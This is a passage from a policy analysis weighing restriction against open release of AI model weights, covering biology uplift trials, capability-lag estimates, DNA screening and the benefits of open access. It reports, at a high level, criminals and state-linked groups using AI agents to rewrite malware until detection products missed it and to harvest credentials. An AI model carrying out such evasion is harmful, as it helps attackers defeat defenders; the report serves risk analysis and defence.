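Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks tested. Language models answer questions and write plans well. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, and mistakes may not show up for days. None of the trials covered the whole process of making a weapon. Participants in the laboratory trial received the room, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

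How much protection inexperience gives is disputed. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since over half of the people without AI learned to grow cells in eight weeks. But very few people completed all the core tasks, which supports the view that inexperience is a barrier.

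The age of the models tested also matters. Participants in the laboratory trial finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. By December 2026, far more capable models were in use. The results of a careful trial will nearly always be about models that people have stopped using, and a finding of little uplift goes out of date faster than a finding of large uplift.

Most trials also recruit beginners, who may not pose the greatest risk. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Experts probably gain speed more than new abilities. A state laboratory may gain little in proportion, but a small improvement there could matter more than a large one for an amateur. Because the people and tasks differ so much, Chan and colleagues warn against comparing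 the trials' uplift figures directly.

### What attackers have already done

In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. Their report drew on advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected the group's malware, its AI agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

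Criminals can work in a similar way. One suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker then collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned in one year for malicious cyber activity. About 560 of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware.

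These records are better evidence that attackers use AI than of how much it helps them, because they have no comparison group. Russian spies broke into government systems long before they had AI, and for them the gain is mostly speed. Anthropic describes individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That would be a much larger gain, but the comparison is the company's judgement, not a measurement. Anthropic also sees only its own users, and it chose these cases because they were unusual.

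All of these attackers used hosted models. Keeping the weights private did not stop them from starting, and one kept going for about three weeks on a stolen access key. But Anthropic could see what they were doing and cut them off. It found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have tighter safeguards. A developer of open-weight models would have no similar record to publish, so the lack of documented cases involving such models is weak evidence of how often criminals use them.

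There is little documented evidence in biology. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic described five cases. In one, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*.

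The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate and chose to be cautious. So these cases don't establish that anyone was trying to build a weapon, but they do suggest that the hard cases involve working scientists, whom the trials have barely studied.

### Attempts multiplied by the chance of success

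Trials measure how much a model helps each person who tries to do harm, but the total risk also depends on how many people try. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. A model raises that expected number by its uplift in percentage points multiplied by the number of attempts by people who can use it.

Suppose ten people a year attempt a mass-casualty attack with access to a model, and the model raises each one's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02%. These figures are invented.

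| Situation | Attempts a year by people with the model | Uplift, in percentage points | Extra successes expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.01 | One in 1,000 years |
| Ten times as many people with access | 100 | 0.01 | One in 100 years |
| Ten times the uplift | 10 | 0.1 | One in 100 years |
| Both | 100 | 0.1 | One in 10 years |

Giving a mediocre model to ten times as many attackers adds as much risk as giving a much better model to the original group. A company therefore can't show that a release is safe just by showing that the uplift per person is small. A very capable model that few people can use may also add less risk than you would expect from its test scores.

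The number of attempted attacks doesn't rise exactly in proportion to access. Some attackers would already have a similar model, so a new release wouldn't add to what they can do. Vetting should reduce the number of attackers among users, but a model that makes an attack look easy could lead people to try it who otherwise never would have. The damage from each successful attack also matters, since one engineered pandemic could do more harm than thousands of cyber thefts.

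Forecasters don't expect risk to rise in proportion to uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, they judged that if a repeat of the laboratory trial showed fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Their estimate may account for laboratory accidents and for the obstacles that remain after someone learns the skills.

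### The trial that would help most

The laboratory trial and Amazon's biology results support open release, since both suggest that AI had not given beginners a large advantage over the internet. Reflection AI's comparison supports releasing one more open-weight model of roughly the same strength, but it provides no evidence about a much stronger one. The computer trial, the agents that outperform experts, the low refusal rates of most open-weight models and the cyber cases all support restriction. The evidence for restriction is stronger in cyber because people have already used AI to do the harm. In biology, the case for restriction depends more on how quickly better models turn good advice into successful laboratory work.

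A better biological trial would compare three groups doing harmless stand-in tasks in a real laboratory. The first group would have only the internet, the second would also have the best existing open-weight model, and the third would instead have the new model with its safeguards removed. The difference in performance between the second and third groups would measure the marginal risk the new model adds per attempt, and the difference between the first and second would measure how much earlier releases already help.

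Such a trial would have to be large. If 6.6% of beginners finish without AI, as in Active Site's trial, it would need about 320 people in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Three groups would need 960 people and, with the same number of sessions per person as in that trial, about 150,000 hours in the laboratory. A trial of people with some training could be much smaller. If 30% of them could finish without AI, about 40 in each group would be enough to detect a doubling. They are also more like the people in Anthropic's biology cases, so it would make sense to start with them.

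The researchers would have to repeat the trial as models improved, though they could rerun the computer-only steps with each new model for far less money. In cyber security, they could test a whole attack safely on a practice network, with skilled and unskilled people in each group. No trial can show how many people would attempt an attack after a release. To estimate that, governments would need incident reports from victims as well as from AI companies.

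## How long restriction lasts, and what the delay can buy

Withholding a model only delays the spread of its abilities, because another company can publish a model that has them. The delay lasts until one does, and its usefulness depends on what people do in the meantime.

### Measuring the lag

Estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months. Much of the disagreement comes from using different tests and counting between different dates.

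The shortest estimates come from general tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a public closed model first matched or beat an open model's score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

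The lag is therefore smallest on the day an open model is released. Kimi K3, the previous version, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. Anyone wanting abilities slightly beyond K3's had to wait for the next stronger open model. If that was K3.1 Pro, released about 100 days later, those abilities took roughly 195 days to become freely available. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

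Other general estimates are longer. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The choice of tests may explain some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, or its questions can end up in their training text by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide.

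The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' cyber abilities in two ways. Models get five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and they also attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matches each open model with the closed model that did about as well and counts the months between their releases. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) makes a similar comparison. Epoch AI combines many cyber tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the October estimate from that index, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) list the scores behind it in *The Epoch Brief*.

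| Estimate | Open model | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6 to 7 months |

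The last figure looks longer mainly because Epoch AI counted up to October, weeks after GLM-5.3 became available. Counting to the release of its weights, as AISI would, gives about five months, so the cyber estimates nearly agree. The lag also seems to be shrinking, since AISI measured six to ten months for most of 2025. But AISI's networks have no active defenders, and some of Epoch AI's scores rest on only a few tests.

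A model can be close to the frontier overall but well behind it in cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the newest closed models in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A developer can also close a gap in one capability by targeting it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

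Nobody seems to have published an equally careful estimate for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right.

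For ordinary laboratory questions there may be no lag. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), one expert graded several models' reports on how to prepare clinical samples. The open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each got 85% at their highest settings and Claude Opus 5 got 75%, while the newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer. This is limited evidence because it comes from one question and one judge. The institutes that measure the cyber lag could measure a biological one in the same way. Until they do, nobody can say how long withholding a biological capability would keep it scarce.

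### Why abilities spread without a leak

Developers keep finding training methods that need less computation, and chips keep providing more computation per dollar. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of these improvements. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the richest developers, gets more performance for the same money. An ability can therefore spread widely while the largest companies stay ahead.

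Both effects show up in the cost of using AI. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that continued, a task that costs $1,000 now would become trivially cheap:

| Years from now | Cost of the same task | What $1,000 buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
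| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 of work |
| 1 | $77 | $13,000 of work |
| 2 | $6 | $169,000 of work |
| 3 | 46 cents | $2.2 million of work |

The middle column shows the access effect. Someone with $100 to spend has to wait about 11 months, and someone with $10 about 22. The right-hand column shows the performance effect, which lets a company with a large budget keep finding new dangerous capabilities before anyone else.

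The 13-fold figure is an average, and individual cases vary widely. The cost of reaching a fixed accuracy on one science test fell about 750-fold in under 18 months, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. Low prices alone don't defeat restriction, because a cheap hosted model can still refuse a request. Price matters most once someone has published comparable weights, because it then determines how many people can run them privately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

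### Using the delay to prepare

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that governments and companies should use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability to strengthen society's defences. She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". The first developer to reach a new capability usually spends a great deal, so only a few organisations have it at first, but many others get it as costs fall. Preventing that for good would mean watching ever smaller developers and ever more ordinary computers, which Toner thinks is unrealistic and authoritarian.

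An adaptation buffer differs from the non-proliferation strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly in its goal. They want to keep catastrophic capabilities away from terrorists indefinitely, while Toner expects most capabilities to spread. The two strategies can involve the same steps in the first few months, because both require developers to test for dangerous capabilities early and secure their weights. An adaptation buffer also requires the developer to tell defenders what it has found, since a hospital or a vaccine maker can't prepare for a capability it doesn't know exists.

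AISI now describes the lag similarly, as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. Even Z.ai, which publishes its models' weights, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first. Two weeks might be enough for a browser maker to fix its worst flaws, but a hospital can't replace old equipment in that time.

### What defenders can do within months

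The clearest example so far comes from software. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could build sophisticated cyber attacks by itself, to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities about five months later. Anthropic employees wrote the paper, and the company has an interest in showing that the restriction was worthwhile. The figure also counts all flaws found, whether or not they were fixed.

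Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did fix them quickly. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits both better models and its own better techniques for steering them and filtering out false reports. So early access helps most if the defender has skilled staff to use it.

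In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the restriction on Mythos didn't matter because freely available models had already closed the gap. That claim seems to have been about two months early. When CAISI tested models on building attacks from known flaws, June's best open model scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. But Uren was right that open models were catching up, and anyone who had planned on the restriction lasting for years would have been badly wrong.

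Fixing a flaw can also show attackers where it was. Open-source projects often publish a correction before the updated program reaches users, which gives attackers time to study it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use such corrections to attack six recent versions of Firefox, in under two days each. Similar attempts against Google Chrome failed. Both browsers now update weekly, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping corrections private until they are ready to ship.

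Fixes take longest to reach devices that don't update themselves. A browser can install a fix overnight, but a factory controller or a hospital scanner may need an engineer's visit, and its manufacturer may no longer exist. The people who fix flaws can also run out of time. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026 that strained emergency responders. Lambert thinks this looks like the system working, because more people are finding and repairing flaws. It could equally mean that defenders found more flaws than they could repair before attackers had the same tools.

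### Screening DNA orders

In biology, DNA order screening is probably the defence that could change fastest. Someone making a pathogen may need to buy DNA. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks the customer's identity. It can refuse a suspicious order no matter which AI model the customer used.

Companies can improve screening software fairly quickly. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in a Microsoft-led study in *Science*, found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening programs missed many of them. The team told the programs' makers before publishing, and updated versions caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. The delay before publication served as a small adaptation buffer. Microsoft and IBBIS later put the study's sensitive details under tiered access.

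Legal rules have moved more slowly. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. No new version had appeared by early 2026, at least eight months after the order. That delay is longer than most estimates of the lag.

Even a restored framework would bind only buyers with federal money. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 to require DNA companies themselves to screen. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law, but European laws often take years to pass and take effect. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so screening protects people much better once nearly every country with DNA companies requires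 it.

### Surveillance, masks and vaccines

Screening DNA orders can't stop a government that makes its own DNA. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defence, which distinguishes lone attackers from state programmes. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but stopping a state programme depends mostly on deterrence by other states. Some defences help against any attacker and against natural outbreaks, though most of these take longer to put in place than the lag lasts.

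| Defence | Possible within about six months | Usually takes years |
|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | Adding cities to an existing programme that tests sewage | Routine detection of unknown pathogens in most countries |
| Protective equipment | Buying reusable respirators for essential workers | Factories that can supply everyone, and cleaner air in buildings |
| Vaccines | Funding early designs for the most worrying virus families | Trials, spare factory capacity and worldwide delivery |

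Sewage testing is easier to set up for known viruses than for engineered ones. The United States started a national programme in September 2020, within months of COVID-19 arriving. But a laboratory that looks for the genetic material of known viruses can miss an engineered one. To find it, the laboratory has to sequence much of the sample and notice something odd, which costs more and needs better-trained staff.

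Respirators are simpler because they work against an airborne pathogen even before anyone has identified it. A government can store reusable ones for years, but it has to buy them before the emergency. In early 2020, nearly every country tried to buy masks at once, and hospitals ran short.

The fastest vaccines in history took longer than the current cyber lag. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, almost 11 months later. Researchers had already spent years studying related viruses. CEPI wants to cut this to 100 days, but people in poorer countries would still have to wait for doses. Even if no vaccine is ready before a dangerous model spreads, the delay can allow time for preparation that makes the next vaccine quicker to develop.

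### When defence takes longer than the lag

The strongest objection to relying on adaptation buffers is that defenders often need years and the buffer lasts months. If a defence takes 24 months to build and the buffer lasts five, people are still exposed for 19 months. By then newer capabilities have begun to spread, so defenders may never catch up. Encryption is a worrying case. In 2022 the US government set 2035 as its target for moving its own systems to encryption that quantum computers can't break, and a five-month buffer would cover only a small part of that time.

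This objection shows that restriction can't solve the problem alone, but a short delay can still prevent harm. Greenblatt tentatively estimates that open models that help amateurs make bioweapons would cause 100,000 extra expected deaths a year. At that rate, a five-month delay would avoid about 42,000 expected deaths. Some attackers would wait, though, and the delay would only postpone their attacks.

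Postponing an attack helps if defences are better when it comes. Suppose the danger falls steadily from its full level to zero over those 24 months. Without a delay, people face the equivalent of 12 months at full danger. If defenders start work when the capability first appears and open models arrive five months later, people avoid the most dangerous months and face the equivalent of about 7.5. A delay lasting 21% of the period would therefore remove 37% of the harm.

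But if defenders start only when the open model comes out, people still face the full 12 months, only five months later. So the value of restriction depends heavily on whether anyone acts during it. Mozilla acted, but American officials let a 90-day task on DNA screening run for at least eight months.

Because AI capabilities keep advancing, broad defences stay useful for longer than narrow ones. A patch fixes one flaw, and an updated screening list catches only the designs its makers thought of. Automatic updates, reusable respirators and cleaner indoor air also work against attacks that nobody has planned yet. Governments can start on these before a new model is tested, so they have much longer than the lag to put them in place.

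## Which forms of access deliver the benefits, and to whom

Keeping a model's weights private gives defenders time, but it also deprives users of any benefits of having the weights that a website or an API can't provide. Researchers have carefully quantified only one of these benefits, the money that open models save.

### What open models save

The best-known estimate comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which used records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to many AI providers and handled a little under 1% of the market. Closed models received about 80% of the traffic, although they cost about six times as much as open ones and scored only about 10% better on common tests.

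Nagle and Yue then simulated moving all of each closed model's traffic, for each week of summer 2025, to an open model that cost less and scored higher, where one existed. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both counts, yet GPT-4.1 got far more use. In the middle estimate, switching would have cut spending by 70.6%, saving customers $24.8 billion a year in a market of about $35.1 billion.

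Customers' actual savings were much smaller. If every open model had been unavailable and its users had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, they would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more.

The $24.8 billion estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that test scores capture everything a customer cares about. A bank may pay extra for a supplier it can sue, and rewriting software for a new model costs money. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this, and add that some customers could save money by moving to a newer closed model. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. But that comparison is across different models, and providers can charge more for popular ones.

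Customers on OpenRouter have since shifted heavily towards open models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that the share of traffic going to closed models from the four leading American companies fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. Use of those models still nearly tripled because total traffic grew so fast. Some large companies are moving to open models too. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on them and wants to reach 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. But Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found in August that open models were still far from the norm in business.

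A closed model can be cheaper to run than an open one. Taboga lists what it cost to run the same set of tests on several models. The closed Grok 4.5 cost $640, the open GLM-5.2 $712, Kimi K3 $2,437, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol $3,443. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* likewise credits cheaper closed models, as well as open ones, with lowering companies' bills.

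The saving also depends on the task. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), the open GLM-5.3-flash matched the best closed models on 50 security tasks for less than a tenth of the cost, provided it could take as many steps as it needed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that on a difficult science test, open models gave the best value at low and middle budgets, while closed models mostly had the lowest error rates.

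All the savings that Nagle and Yue estimated would go to people using hosted models. OpenRouter's customers send their requests to a company that runs the weights for them, and they pay less because hosts of the same open model compete on price. A developer could create some of that competition by licensing its weights to a few approved hosts, although the hosts would probably have to pay a fee and pass it on to customers.

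### What only the weights can provide

The evidence for the other benefits is mostly counts of projects and individual examples. Özcan and colleagues note that few studies have examined the economic impact of advanced open-weight models. They instead use estimates for open-source software, such as a long-run contribution of about 2.2% to GDP, but these may not apply to AI.

Some scientific work requires access to a model's weights or something close to it. For example, a researcher may want to record what happens inside a model when it gives a false answer, then change part of that activity and see whether the answer changes. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the models used in research papers about language models. Among papers that used a single family of models, 22% used Qwen, which was about half of all the open-weight choices, so roughly 44% used an open model. The count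 doesn't show how many of those papers needed the weights, since a student may pick Qwen because it is free.

The privacy benefit of running a model locally is plausible but hard to measure. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records elsewhere, and Kulp reports that open models are more popular in highly regulated industries. But nobody seems to have published a study comparing hospitals that run their own models with those that use a hosted service.

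Some evidence suggests that a hospital using an open-weight model wouldn't have to accept worse answers. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. A cautious group of open-weight models had what the study calls hard failures in 4.2% to 7.7% of cases, compared with about 21% for the boldest closed models. But the researchers used all nine through APIs, so they didn't test whether a hospital could run one of the open-weight models well.

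Open weights also help where internet access is poor. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Where there is some signal, a hosted model may be enough. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes low-cost tools that work through text messages and voice calls on basic phones. It reports gains in medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and lesson planning, and not all of these gains depend on open weights.

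How well hosted models serve a language depends on its commercial market. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* cites better Korean in frontier models as one reason AI use rose so quickly in South Korea. Te reo Māori has almost no commercial market, so a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds its own speech models. Governments have also adapted open weights for smaller languages. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists Bulgarian, Danish and Polish projects built at least partly on Mistral's models, and one in Uganda built on Qwen. Such adaptation is probably the clearest benefit of open weights, since a country that fine-tunes a hosted model can't take the result elsewhere. But the list of projects doesn't show how well the models work or how many people use them.

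Few of these examples need a frontier model. The cassava tool fits on a phone, and governments have mostly adapted models that were well behind the best closed ones. Withholding a few of the most dangerous models would therefore leave most of these benefits in place, at least while developers keep releasing other good models.

### Who uses AI, and where

Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 have used a generative AI product in a given period, using anonymised data from its own products and adjusting for differences between countries in devices and internet access. The figures below come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) and, for the latest period, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North is roughly the richer countries and the Global South the poorer ones.

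| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

AI use grew by about a quarter in both the North and the South, so people in the North were about 1.8 times as likely as people in the South to use AI at both the start and the end of the period. The gap between them grew in percentage points, which Microsoft calls a widening divide.

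Google's figures also show that AI use per person closely follows GDP per person, 邱 (2026) reports in *AI也有貧富差距？*. But there are large exceptions. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, ranked only 21st in Microsoft's latest figures, with 33% of working-age people using AI. The United Arab Emirates had reached 70% by March.

Most ordinary use is probably hosted. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* counts visitors to the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Across the countries it covers, the average share of people using them rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. The count leaves out people who use AI only through other companies' software.

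There are no comparable figures for open weights, because models running on private machines don't send usage data to anyone. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of open models by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier, but it groups them by the developer's region, not the user's. Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. None of the survey's eight regions covers sub-Saharan Africa, so the survey can't show whether open weights reach the countries where supporters expect them to help most.

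Microsoft found that DeepSeek's use was highest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and was rising across Africa. American AI companies don't officially serve most of those five countries. DeepSeek's models can be downloaded, but most people there presumably use its free chatbot instead. A student in Havana who uses the chatbot benefits from a foreign company's willingness to serve Cuba, and could lose access if the company changed its mind.

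### What it takes to run a large open model

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few people can run it. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at about half a byte each, and the chips need more memory for the text they are processing.

| Chips | Servers | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 8 AMD MI355X | 1 | A deployment guide from the chipmaker AMD |
| 16 Nvidia H200 | 2 | *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report |
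| 32 Nvidia H100 | 4 | A test by the cloud company Hyperstack |
| 64 or more | Varies | Moonshot's advice for a working service, as relayed by the hosting company Northflank |

The 32 H100s rent for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year if they run all the time. Buying them at $25,000 each would cost $800,000, not including the servers. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so four need about 40 kilowatts, plus cooling. A rural clinic with solar panels may have only a few kilowatts in total.

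Renting a cluster also makes sense only for heavy users. Moonshot's own API launched at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. With three tokens read for each one written, the average is $6 per million, so the cluster's daily rent of $1,536 would buy 256 million tokens through the API. A hospital or a university department would rarely use anywhere near that many in a day, but AT&T uses 45 billion and could easily justify its own machines.

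Skills are a further barrier. In Mozilla's survey, 27% of developers named computing costs as a problem with open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% the difficulty of deployment. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Open models also reached production, meaning everyday use in a product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Taboga reports that even Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of launching K3 because it didn't have enough computing capacity.

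*The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that organisations without GPUs can run small open models on ordinary servers, though these models are somewhat less capable. On a general index of AI progress, Mozilla puts the best model that fits on one server ten points below the leading model, and the best that fits on one GPU 23 points below. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* says that poor electricity supply, weak internet connections and limited skills hold countries back even where people are free to use AI.

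### Three users

Suppose a hospital wants summaries of its patient records, an independent researcher wants to study what happens inside a model when it deceives someone, and a public health laboratory in a low-income country wants help with test results and outbreak reports. The laboratory has six staff, and its power and internet fail for hours at a time.

| Form of access | Hospital | Safety researcher | Public health laboratory |
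|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat | Only for questions without patient details | Can study answers, but not their causes | Good for general questions while the connection works |
| API | Enough if the law lets records leave the building | Can study many more answers | Can also process test reports in batches |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Can match the hospital's style of notes | Can see how training changes behaviour | Might improve a local language |
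| Vetted access | Doesn't change where records go | Enough if it includes the model's internals | Can unblock questions about pathogens |
| Weights for approved holders | Enough even if records must stay on site | Enough if the licence allows publication | A large model needs too much power |
| Open weights | Same as for approved holders | Enough, with nobody's permission | A small model works during outages |

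For many hospitals, the least permissive form of access that works is an API under a contract that stops the provider from keeping records. Mozilla lists such contracts and compliance with American health privacy rules among the things closed providers still do better. API access is also cheap. A hospital that summarised 1,000 notes a day, with 4,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens for each, would pay about $27 a day at Kimi K3's launch prices. A hospital in Europe or America might not be able to use Moonshot's own API, but the price gives a rough idea of the cost.

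If the law requires a hospital to keep its records on site, the hospital needs its own copy of a model's weights to summarize them, but the weights don't have to be public. A developer could license them to hospitals and forbid copying. Few developers offer their best models this way, so the hospital would probably download a smaller open model and accept somewhat weaker summaries.

The researcher could manage with vetted access that goes deeper than most companies now allow. Under Shevlane's proposal, she would send in code and get back only the results. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* recommends both this kind of closed environment and downloads for verified researchers, modelled on how biomedical databases share patient data.

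If the company decides who gets access, it can turn away a researcher who criticizes it or end her access after an embarrassing result, so independent research would require someone else to run the scheme. Until then, open weights are the least permissive form of access she can count on. An older or smaller model is often enough for developing a method, but studying an open model, however capable, won't show her whether a particular closed model deceives its users.

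The laboratory needs hosted chat for most of its work, and at Kimi K3's prices 200 short questions a day would cost about $2. It also needs a way to apply for vetted access, because some of its questions about pathogens could trigger biology safeguards, and the reviewer should not reject it for having few publications. During an outage, a small open model on a laptop could still help to draft a report or translate advice. Publishing the weights of a frontier model would give the laboratory very little directly, because it could not run them, but it might benefit if a company in the region hosted the model at a lower price.

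### Whether hosted access is enough

Hosted access is probably enough for most users, who want an answer and don't mind where the model runs. Most people's tasks are no harder than Tinder's, and the company's technology chief, quoted by 机器之心, thinks current frontier models are already good enough for about 90% of its tasks.

Counting only the people who need model weights understates the benefit of releasing the weights, though, because others depend on what those people make. A few engineers in Uganda can adapt a model that thousands of people then use through a website. Those thousands only need hosted access, but their service wouldn't exist if nobody had released the weights.

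Supporters of openness also reply that a hosted service that is good enough now may not remain available. Providers have raised prices, blocked regions and retired models, but having a model's weights helps more with some of these problems than with others.

DeepSeek, a developer of open models, raised its output prices on 16 August 2026 to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla calls this the first list-price rise for an open model. Customers could look for another company to host the same weights, a choice that customers of a closed model don't have. Still, Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about 60-fold in 45 months. While competition remains that strong, most customers facing a price rise can switch to a different model, and the main burden is the work of switching.

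Regional blocks are harder to get around. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API requests from places it didn't officially support, including China, where developers had been using workarounds. Chinese companies quickly offered them free credit to switch, so most had an alternative. A country without its own AI companies would be more vulnerable, especially if several providers had to obey the same government, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed. Open weights offer such a country real protection if someone there can run them.

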